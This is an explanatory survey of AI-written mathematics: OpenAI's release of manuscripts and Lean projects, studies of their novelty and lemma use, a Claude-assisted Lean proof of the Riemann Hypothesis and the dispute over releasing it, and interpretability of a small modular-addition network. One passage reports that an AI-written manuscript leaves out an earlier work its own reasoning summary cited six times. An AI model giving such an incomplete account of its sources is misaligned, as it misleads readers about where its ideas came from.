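Specialists took about seven weeks to understand the ideas behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. On 6 October 2026, before they had finished, OpenAI published another 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI. The release groups them into 372 families, each about one problem or a few related ones. Many of the problems are famous. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can solve certain problems approximately, and a claimed refutation of Hadwiger's conjecture, which relates the number of colours a graph needs to its structure.

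None of the manuscripts had been peer reviewed at release, and OpenAI withdrew three the next day. The release also contains 524 Lean projects. Aryal reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, roughly 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Some manuscripts are nearly 200 pages long, so mathematicians who hope to learn from the release must first decide what to read.

### Looking for reusable ideas in 38 families

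In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched the release for reusable ideas rather than trying to establish which theorems are true. A lemma may be valid and useful even if the proof around it fails. The survey covers 38 families, chosen because their problems are well known.

For each family, a language model (Claude Fable 5.1) read the manuscript, the Lean files and, where OpenAI had released one, a summary of the reasoning that led to the proof. It usually picked out up to three candidate devices, such as a new lemma or construction, and traced what each one did in the proof. It then searched the literature for the device and its closest relatives, and gave one of four verdicts:

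- *New*: the search found no precedent, although the parts may be classical.
- *New combination*: the ingredients are established, but their combination or application appears new.
- *Incremental*: the device refines a known technique.
- *Unclear*: the evidence does not support a verdict.

In a second stage, Xie, with help from GPT-6, compared the reported theorems and some supporting arguments with the release and corrected mistakes. The finished card for each family lists the claim, the devices, the known results behind them and the steps that most need checking.

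### One entry in full: depth-three circuits

Family 112 concerns circuits with three layers of AND and OR gates. These circuits accept an input if it satisfies at least one of many CNFs. A CNF is a list of clauses that must all be true, and a clause is true if at least one of its alternatives is true. The manuscript describes a problem solvable in polynomial time and claims that, for every constant A, these circuits need more than 2^(A√n) gates to solve it once the input length n is large enough. The best previous lower bound for an explicit problem was 2^(1.282√n).

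A rough calculation shows where √n comes from and what the new lemma changes. Suppose a circuit has 2^k gates, and we set most of the input bits at random, leaving each one free with probability p, so that about pn stay free. Clauses much longer than k are almost always true, so we can ignore them and assume a width of about k. The manuscript's problem is designed so that, with m bits free, no narrow CNF has a correlation above 2^(−m/8) with the correct answers. But if the circuit is correct, at least one of its CNFs must cover about a 2^(−k) fraction of the accepted inputs. So if the random setting makes the circuit's CNFs behave like narrow ones, k must be at least about pn/8. With p = C/k, this gives k² ≥ Cn/8, so k is at least √(C/8) times √n.

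Johan Håstad's switching lemma, the standard tool for simplifying CNFs, is useful here only if C is below 1/5. The new lemma works for any constant C, so the multiple of √n can be as large as we like.

It does this by writing the simplified CNF as a weighted sum of narrower ones, with some negative weights. For example, the value of "x or y" is 1 minus the value of "not x and not y", which replaces a clause of width 2 with a constant and a CNF of width 1. Doing this separately for N clauses and multiplying out would produce 2^N terms. The lemma instead averages over the clauses, which keeps the expected total size of the weights below a bound that does not depend on N. A problem that correlates little with any narrow CNF then correlates little with the whole sum.

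The card also explains what the argument depends on. Depth-three circuits with about 2^√n gates, up to a constant in the exponent, can decide whether the number of ones in an input is odd, so the argument must not apply to that problem. A larger C requires CNFs of greater (though still fixed) width, so the argument needs the bound of 2^(−m/8) to hold for all such widths. The bound does hold for all of them in the manuscript's problem, but not in the odd-or-even problem.

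The survey rates the lemma as new, but it rates a supporting step, which splits a CNF into sparser ones, as incremental. Xie checked selected identities in the lemma but did not complete the literature comparison for its averaging step. The improvement over √n is tiny because the factor multiplying √n grows extremely slowly with n.

Xie also reports using the lemma to prove that, for the same problem, circuits of any fixed depth D ≥ 3 need at least 2^(c(n log n / log log n)^(1/(D−1))) gates for large n, where c > 0 depends on D. At depth three, this is a much larger improvement than the original manuscript's. It would be good evidence that the extracted idea is reusable, but other specialists cannot yet judge it from the survey, which leaves the proof to a separate paper.

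### What the other entries contain

The idea in Family 196 is easier to state. Irving Kaplansky conjectured that, for a group where only the identity has finite order, multiplying two non-zero sums of group elements never gives zero. The manuscript claims a counterexample in which coefficients count only as odd or even. It pairs each term of one sum with each term of the other, then links pairs that have the same product so that every pair has an odd number of links. Each link has two ends, so the number of ends in any connected cluster is even, and the cluster must contain an even number of pairs. These pairs all have the same product, so their products cancel.

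This explains why the product is zero, but not why the two sums are non-zero or why the group has the required property. Those parts use a random graph with at least about e^300,000 vertices. The survey describes the whole construction as a combination of known ideas and calls only a step in this harder part "new". The easiest idea to explain may therefore not be what a specialist would learn from the proof.

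Across the 38 families, Xie found that the manuscripts often apply an established theorem in a new setting, and found no new general theory. One manuscript uses a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to study a group, and another uses a 2009 theorem about circuits in number theory. Several prove that something exists without constructing it.

Some manuscripts omit the sources of their ideas. The reasoning summary for one on the motion of charged particles cites a closely related earlier work six times, but the finished manuscript never mentions it. Other entries show dependencies that a reader might miss. For example, the claim that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have rational solutions depends on two other unverified manuscripts in the release.

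These findings are leads for specialists to check. Language models did the first reading and the literature searches, and some comparisons in the second half of the survey relied on a model's memory instead of a new search. Nobody independently validated the novelty verdicts. The survey marks 19 families as having a Lean proof of the main result, but Xie compiled none of them and only partially inspected the coverage of two. Because the chosen problems are famous, the results may not be typical of the other 334 families.

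### Removing and inserting lemmas

Logicians can measure some of a proof's structure without deciding which ideas are important. They call the use of a lemma a *cut*. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen showed that, in standard systems of logic, one can always remove the cuts from a proof, which leaves its *cut-free form*. In simple cases, removing a cut means copying the lemma's proof into every place that uses the lemma.

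Suppose a staircase has two rules: you can reach step 0, and from any step you can reach the next one. A proof without lemmas that you can reach step 2^n has to apply the second rule 2^n times. With lemmas, you can first show that you can climb two steps from any step by applying the rule twice. Using that lemma twice shows that you can climb four, and so on. Each lemma doubles the distance, so n lemmas are enough, and the proof's length is proportional to n. For step 1,024, ten lemmas with two applications each replace 1,024 applications of the rule.

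Removing cuts can make proofs far longer than this. In 1984, the philosopher George Boolos gave an example of a proof that takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

In *Algorithmic introduction of quantified cuts* (2014), Stefan Hetzl, Alexander Leitsch and colleagues worked in the other direction, with algorithms that look for lemmas that would shorten a cut-free proof. Suppose the proof reaches step 4 by applying the staircase rule at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3. These are exactly the sums of a number from {0, 2} and a number from {0, 1}. The method uses the second set to form a lemma that applies the rule at y and y + 1, for any y, and the first set to decide where to use it, at 0 and 2. After simplification, the lemma is that you can get from any step y to step y + 2. The method builds its lemmas from the vocabulary of the original proof, so it can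 find a repeated pattern but would not have introduced colour to the chessboard.

Removing lemmas can also help people understand a proof. In 1955 Hillel Fürstenberg used topology to prove that there are infinitely many primes. In his proof, a set of integers is open if every member belongs to an endless, evenly spaced sequence inside the set, and closed if the integers outside it form an open set. The multiples of any prime form a closed set. By a general lemma, any finite number of closed sets together form a closed set, so if there were finitely many primes, the integers divisible by at least one of them would form a closed set. The remaining integers, 1 and −1, would then form an open set, which is impossible because two numbers cannot contain an endless sequence.

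We can apply the argument directly to the number 1, without the general lemma. For each prime p, the sequence 1, 1 + p, 1 + 2p and so on avoids the multiples of p. If the spacing is instead the product of all the primes, the sequence avoids the multiples of every prime at once. Its second term is that product plus 1, which is the number in Euclid's classical proof.

In *CERES* (2008), Matthias Baaz, Stefan Hetzl and colleagues used a partly automated method for removing cuts to obtain Euclid's argument from Fürstenberg's. They already knew Euclid's proof, so they were only demonstrating the method. But the example shows that a proof's lemmas can hide a simple construction as well as organise a long argument.

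### How well AI-written proofs use lemmas

Aryal compared how OpenAI and the people who wrote Mathlib used lemmas. Aryal compiled a random sample of 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and measured about 26,000 proofs of at least ten steps, and about 143,000 from Mathlib.

A program removes every cut from a proof and looks for repeated pieces. Suppose a ten-step piece occurs three times. Written out in full, it takes 30 steps. Making it a lemma reduces the total to 14, because proving it takes ten steps, naming it takes one and the three references take one each. The program calculates how much the author's space-saving lemmas could shorten the cut-free proof, and how much naming every repeated piece worth naming could shorten it. The first saving divided by the second, both measured on a logarithmic scale, is the share of the available compression that the author achieved.

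| Proofs | All proofs | Proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's release | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing, by the AI system Gauss | 14% | 33% |

The second column leaves out proofs that call Lean's automated tactics, because these tactics write long, repetitive arguments into the finished proof, and an author cannot name the pieces inside them. Leaving these proofs out narrows the gap but does not close it. Human research projects are also a fairer comparison than Mathlib, whose contributors review and polish one another's proofs, although the human sample came from only two research efforts.

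The percentages can exaggerate the practical difference. Aryal's averages imply that naming every worthwhile repetition would make a typical OpenAI proof about 8% shorter than its cut-free form, and a Mathlib proof about 3% shorter. The lemmas already in the proofs save about 2% in both, so OpenAI's share is low because its proofs contain more repetition.

The method also counts only exact repetition. In the staircase proof, each application of the rule starts from a different step, so the program would find almost no repetition to remove, even though lemmas shorten the proof enormously. A low score is reasonable evidence that an author left repeated arguments in the proof, but it does not show that a key idea is missing.

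Aryal checked the measurements against theorems they had to satisfy. One check initially failed for more than half of the Mathlib proofs it applied to, which exposed two errors in the program. After further corrections, the check passed for every proof tested.

A separate comparison used only the types of step in each proof. The mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of the library. Treating each call to automation as a single step reduced the ratio to 3.7. Some of the remaining difference may come from the proofs' subjects, which the comparison did not control for.

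### Reproving Euclid

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, avoided that problem by having models prove the same theorems as a human author. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, with three runs for Opus and one for each of the others. For each proposition, the model was given only the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could use, and had to list everything it cited. They compared these lists with the citations in Thomas Heath's English edition.

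The similarity between two proofs' citation lists is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The citations in the three Opus runs had an average similarity of about 0.68 with one another but only 0.37 with Heath's. Comparisons between different models showed the same pattern. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Heath's. Roughly half of the extra AI citations were to results that Heath's proof depended on indirectly.

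Li and colleagues conclude that AI models tend to build proofs "from the ground up" instead of citing later, more established results. If so, these proofs may be harder to follow because a reader has to recognise a familiar theorem from its parts.

However, some of the difference probably arises because the models had to list every item they used, while Heath's edition leaves many definitions and axioms unstated. In the researchers' own classification, about 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same route as Heath's at a different level of detail, and 27% took a different route. Fable took a different route in 34 cases and Astra in 161. Opus was more likely to depart from Heath on propositions with longer human proofs, so the differences could be larger in research mathematics, but the study did not test this.

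### Sharing results that nobody has digested

Li and colleagues note that in September 2026 twenty-five Fields medallists signed an open letter arguing that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding. It is therefore important to say what a newly released proof has and has not achieved.

In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI discovery at this scale is ethical, how researchers should release the results and how they should organise the work of digesting them. Their benchmark of 29 open problems shows why a correctness check is not enough. Many of the problems give a family of polynomials, and the solver must find what the coefficients count. In a solved example, one of the polynomials is 1 + 2q + q² + q³, and the objects are the five paths of up and right steps across a 3-by-3 grid that never go below the diagonal. One path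 has no whole squares between it and the diagonal, two paths have one square, one path has two and one path has three. The numbers of paths, 1, 2, 1 and 1, match the coefficients, and the same rule works for grids of every size.

Someone could also get the right coefficients by arbitrarily assigning the numbers 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 to the five paths, but this would explain nothing. Lean could confirm that a proposed rule always gives the right polynomial, but not that the rule is a meaningful answer. Cainelli and colleagues therefore use an automatic checker, then a language model that looks for arbitrary rules. Even a submission that passes both is only a candidate until an expert has reviewed it. OpenAI's researchers obtained proposed solutions to several of the problems, but these are still only candidates.

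Xie proposes extending the cards to all 372 families and indexing them by method as well as by problem, so that people can find a technique without knowing which theorem it came from. Reviewers could also use the cards to see which lemmas and unverified manuscripts a result depends on. Aryal wants an archive that keeps failures and corrections visible and records each proof's origin, dependencies and software version. The version matters because a proof may stop compiling when the library changes. Moving everything to one version of Lean and Mathlib lost 20% of the theorems in the sphere-packing project, and longer proofs were more likely to fail.

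An index or archive could save time for the experts Tao considers scarce, though it would not supply more of them. OpenAI's own records already need this kind of work. Xie found that the release's Lean catalogue omits the result on Mark Naimark's problem about operator algebras, even though the result has a complete formal proof according to the release's documentation.

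## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the same day as his unforced fluid result with Buckmaster, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's language model, Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code and came with no paper. OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof did come with a paper, though specialists found it hard to read.

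In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend from the values of s where the sum is finite to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given number stays about as close to its expected value as possible.

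### The release and its certification

The proof is split into 175,187 Lean files, called modules, and has almost no comments. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge posted the code with a four-page note in which he says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. According to Hindustan Times, he warns in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

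The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof on four grounds. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement, not one that merely looks like it. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

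Four more theorems in the code extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which play a similar role for primes that leave a given remainder, such as 1 when divided by 4. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof does not cover the wider families of L-functions that mathematicians expect to follow the same pattern.

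This certification is enough for some purposes. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with existing Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, which limits the sum of a number's divisors and is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. They did not need to know how Alpöge's proof works. But the certification does not explain the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities left the explanation to other mathematicians.

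### From primes to zeros

Bartosz Naskręcki's online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components. The last few turn the hypothesis into a question about primes. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The proof studies

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over whole numbers n up to y, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The last two terms subtract roughly what the sum should be.

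Apart from a constant, log 2π ≈ 1.838, and a tiny correction, G is a sum of waves, one for each zero of zeta that the hypothesis concerns. A zero's real part determines how quickly its wave grows. If every real part is 1/2, the waves never add up to more than about 0.046√y. At y = 10, for example, G is about 1.861, so the waves contribute about 0.023, well below the limit of 0.146. A zero with real part 0.6 would produce a wave that grows like y^0.6, which would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √y.

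An upper bound on G is enough to rule out such a zero. The zero's wave would rise as well as fall, so it would eventually push G above the bound. The proof gives an upper bound only slightly weaker than √y for positive combinations of sums like G. This bound holds for all y from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. Complex analysis then rules out zeros with real part above 1/2. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so there are none with real part below 1/2 either.

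### Where the bound comes from

The hard part is proving the upper bound. Alpöge says his argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar problem about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution of the equation. If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and every solution is a zero ten times over, there are at most 100 solutions. But repeated zeros are defined through derivatives, and it is not obvious what the derivative of a whole number would be.

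Divisibility can similarly limit a weighted sum over primes, which is the kind of bound the proof needs. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 2³ and 5² must be at least 200. Taking logarithms, 3 log 2 + 2 log 5 is at most the logarithm of the number, so a limit on the number's size also limits this sum. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* (2026) identifies this tension between high divisibility and limited size as one of the proof's central ideas, although the proof's objects are far more complicated than whole numbers.

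Alpöge's proof builds these objects with theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. A chain of lifts replaces Stepanov's repeated zeros. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea that the chain's length should grow like the square root of the length of the prime sum. A sum over primes up to a million would then need roughly 1,000 lifts.

Lean has checked the whole proof, including the hard estimate. Naskręcki's guide also records a separate check that the bound on primes implies the Riemann Hypothesis, so readers can rely on that implication without understanding where the bound comes from. The account of what the theta lifts achieve is less certain, because it comes from Alpöge's note and early readings of the code. Lean cannot confirm that the conflict between divisibility and size is the key idea.

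### The first written accounts

The most detailed mathematical guide is *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page working draft that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote with the help of three AI systems. The draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates about Dirichlet characters, the weights used to define Dirichlet L-functions. It proves the two estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright, so the inequality remains unproved in the draft. It also works through the simplest case of the construction, which involves a figure-of-eight curve called the lemniscate.

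A shorter derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), followed on 2 December. It uses only inert primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. For example, among numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers, 3 and 7 are inert, but 5 is not because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Restricting a sum to inert primes amounts to taking half the difference between the ordinary sum and one weighted by a Dirichlet character. A zero of the character's L-function could therefore cancel the effect of a zeta zero at the same point. Holtz uses a large sieve, a tool for averaging over many characters, to find a character for which the zeta zero's effect remains. She also shows that studying the sum at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on) is enough.

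Holtz does not derive the arithmetic bound either. The two accounts simplify the steps from the bound to the hypothesis, but a specialist could not yet use them to rebuild the proof of the bound.

### Maps of the code

Other volunteers started with the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) displays it as a treemap, in which each module is a rectangle whose area represents its length or another measure of size. Readers can open a module or highlight every module that mentions a term. A script produces the counts, and the totals agree with independent checks, so the map reliably shows where the code is. It is less reliable for finding ideas, because a module can carry out a step of the argument without containing its name.

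The page also includes an import graph, which shows dependencies between whole files. Every file except the last is imported by at least one other, and the longest chain of imports has 203 files. These figures are exact, but an import shows only that one file can use another's contents, not which theorems it uses, if any.

To show which areas of mathematics the proof involves, a classifier predicts each module's field from the names of its objects and theorems. Its predictions match a language model's labels about half the time. This does not measure accuracy, because the language model can also be wrong, but it is probably much better than chance given the number of fields. The map may give a fair impression of the overall mix, though the label on any particular module is unreliable.

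A blueprint by the GitHub user jae-63 comes closer to an outline of the argument. It matches the steps in a timeline from Alpöge's note to names in the Lean code, and the treemap marks each match as clear, plausible or weak. jae-63 found the matches by searching the code and reading parts of it, and parts of the timeline paraphrase a summary by Claude that Alpöge could not vouch for. A match may therefore identify the right object in the code but misstate its purpose.

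Naskręcki's guide, part of a project called riemann-rev, is the most useful of these aids for logical questions. It cites specific lines of code for each component and states which logical links Lean has checked in isolation. Each of the two checks assumes the difficult estimates and derives the final theorems from them, which establishes precisely what the estimates are for. The guide's descriptions of how the proof obtains the estimates still depend on someone having read the code correctly.

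### Why the biggest parts may not matter

Because the code is so repetitive, the area that a part of it takes up in the treemap and the number of modules that import it are poor guides to its importance in the proof. Suppose a program copies a 100-line argument into 1,000 modules with small changes. The argument then takes up 100,000 lines, and a basic file that all the copies use is imported 1,000 times. Replacing the copies with one general lemma would reduce these figures to about 100 lines and one import without changing the idea. A crucial step, meanwhile, may occur only once, and no other module imports the last module, which completes the proof.

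Much of the proof's length also has little to do with new ideas. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* (2026), a project called rh-trim found that the final argument accounts for only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including established theories not yet in Mathlib.

The same project tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything the final theorems do not use. This would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the shortened version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. A dependency graph can show that most of the original code was in use, but not that hardly any of it was necessary.

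Sernau describes unfolding definitions into one long, flat proof, simplifying it, and then folding it back up. This let him remove repetition across modules. The process resembles how logicians remove cuts, or uses of lemmas, from a proof and insert better ones. Some sections needed new arguments, one of which eliminated the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, a question about number systems built from roots of 1. Claude wrote all the code, with direction from Sernau and his colleagues.

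Rubinstein confirmed that the compact version proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accept it. A longer version of about 300,000 lines includes explanations and a reader's guide. When ITHome reported on the release, no mathematician had read the whole proof and there was no accompanying paper.

Estimates of how long a readable version would be are still rough. Alpöge's note mentions a written draft of more than 250,000 pages. ITHome scaled this figure down in proportion to the code and got just under 1,300 pages for the compact proof. But Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge later said he had been joking about the 250,000 pages, so ITHome's estimate has little basis.

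Actual attempts at a full written version provide better evidence. Root.cz reports that by 1 December the rh-lean-roadmap project had produced 1,687 pages and Naskręcki had produced 1,155. AI systems did much of the writing, and nobody had independently reviewed either version in full. Both versions may contain mistakes that the Lean proof does not, as the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper showed. They also describe the argument step by step, so an account for specialists who already know the background could be quite different in length.

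### What mathematicians want to know

James Maynard was 98 or 99 percent sure of the result on the day of its release, but told the New York Times that "we really wanted to know why it was true". So far, readers can see how a bound on primes excludes zeros off the line, and they have a plausible account of how divisibility leads to the bound, but they do not have a proof of the bound that a specialist can follow from beginning to end.

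According to Understanding AI, Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile hopes for such a connection. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he compares a proof that mathematicians understand to a Rosetta Stone that would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. The use of Stepanov's strategy for ordinary primes is promising, but nobody has yet shown that the new method solves unrelated problems.

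On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to the Dedekind zeta functions of two large classes of number systems. An independent check found that the code compiles and relies on three additional assumptions, which are meant to be published theorems. No one has yet confirmed that the assumptions match those theorems, so Root.cz treats the extension as unconfirmed. If it holds up, it will be the first good evidence that other people can reuse the method.

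Alpöge thinks the Riemann Hypothesis "should be easy" and expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary. The shortened proof partly supports this view, since it shows that the material on Vandiver's conjecture is not needed. But it is still 76,000 lines long, and it does not show that an easy proof exists.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Tao ranks this proof as the least digested of three AI-assisted results announced the same day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

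### The dispute over releasing the proof

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. The proof failed Tao's expert-talk test, and releasing it left other people to work out what the code was doing. Alpöge later conceded that it was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first.

The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), defended the release in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. He asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He argued that Conrad's standard belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that proof and understanding are now separate. He also thought Alpöge was not claiming credit in the traditional sense. Calegari borrowed an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt and compared Alpöge to someone who finds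 a book in a library of all possible books and takes it off the shelf for others to read. When a reader objected that this made Alpöge sound too passive, Calegari agreed and said he did not know how to judge the achievement.

Another reader pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands all of it. The comparison helps Calegari less than it may seem to, because the many specialists who produced the classification understood their own parts, while no human had read large parts of Alpöge's proof when he released it.

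On the same day, Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo released a second claimed proof, an unfinished 940-page draft written without AI. Conrad considered it credible and without major gaps, according to a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* (2026). Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems with it. Calegari was sceptical of the draft but gave little weight to the AI objections, and he disliked the press's portrayal of the two releases as a contest between people and machines. The draft had the opposite problem to Alpöge's proof, since Masullo could explain his argument but nobody had established that it was correct.

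Calegari is right that discarding a correct proof would have been a waste, though Alpöge could have waited to release it. Sernau's much shorter version appeared only five days later and would have been a better starting point for readers. But Alpöge could not have known that a shorter version would come so soon, and the public release led to independent verification within a day and a first draft of Rubinstein's guide the day after the announcement.

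## A small network fully taken apart: modular addition

The weights of a neural network have no stated meaning, unlike the lines of the Riemann proof. Researchers have still worked out nearly the whole computation of one very small network. Later work on similar networks showed how hard it is to be sure such an explanation is right.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 + 50, the answer is 37. The input is three symbols: the two numbers, a and b, and an equals sign. The network stores a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each symbol. An attention layer gathers information from a and b, using weights that depend on the input. The result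 passes through 512 neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Finally, the network scores each of the 113 possible answers and chooses the one with the highest score.

The network has about 226,000 weights, none designed for arithmetic, and it starts without even the information that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and his co-authors trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

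### The extracted algorithm

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds angles. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
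3. Score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the c with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. In step 3, this happens exactly when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer always gets the highest score.

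We can work out 5 + 6 modulo 7 by hand in the same way, with 7 in place of 113. For k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 6 becomes (0.62, −0.78). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(0.62) − (−0.97)(−0.78) ≈ −0.90 and a sine of (−0.97)(0.62) + (−0.22)(−0.78) ≈ −0.43. These are the cosine and sine of four sevenths of a turn, so the answer is 4. The scores for k = 1 and k = 2 are:

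| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Total | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 |

Candidate 4 scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best candidates with one frequency, but the gap grows to 1.60 with two, because different candidates come close at different frequencies.

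Extra frequencies matter much more modulo 113. The network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues found regular waves in the embeddings, the attention weights, the neurons and the final scores. Waves alone would not show that the network uses these identities, so they also checked the intermediate quantities. Ten combinations of neuron outputs, two for each frequency, closely matched the predicted sines and cosines of w(a + b). A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

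They then removed frequencies from the network's scores. The network's original *loss*, a measure of error that is lower when the network is more confident in correct answers, was about 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The rest of the signal was therefore slightly harmful noise, at least for this task, and the short description performed better than the original network.

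The extraction also helped explain why the network succeeds so suddenly. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the angle calculation, but its answers to new pairs remained poor. Training penalised large weights, and this penalty then removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the calculation. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only during this last stage. However, the explanation does not predict when the jump will come, and the measurements only make sense for a network that uses these frequencies.

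### The Clock and the Pizza

Similar networks can solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They call the algorithm described above the Clock. It has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, which an attention layer makes easier because its weights depend on the input. When they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, the network still placed the numbers on circles but then used what they call the Pizza algorithm.

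The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Modulo 7, the pairs 2 + 2, 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 5 + 6 all sum to 4, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to find the nearest line, which amounts to finding the right slice of pizza. The midpoints for 2 + 2 and 5 + 6 are on opposite sides of the centre, so the network needs to treat opposite slices alike. It can do this with absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

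This algorithm is less reliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Its score for a candidate c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. In the modulo 7 example, the correct answer scores 0.90 for 5 + 6 but only 0.22 for 0 + 4. With the Clock, it scores 1 for both sums.

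This difference lets us tell the algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed on pairs at particular distances, as the Pizza formula predicts. The full network compensates by using several circles that are weak at different distances. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the reduced network's scores, but the Clock formula, which was the wrong algorithm, still explained about 75%. A fairly good fit to a network's outputs is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless someone has compared that explanation with the alternatives.

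Zhong and his co-authors also varied the strength of attention continuously. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza, those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the Clock. Some networks seemed to mix the two. Many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and at most 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the paper does not explain.

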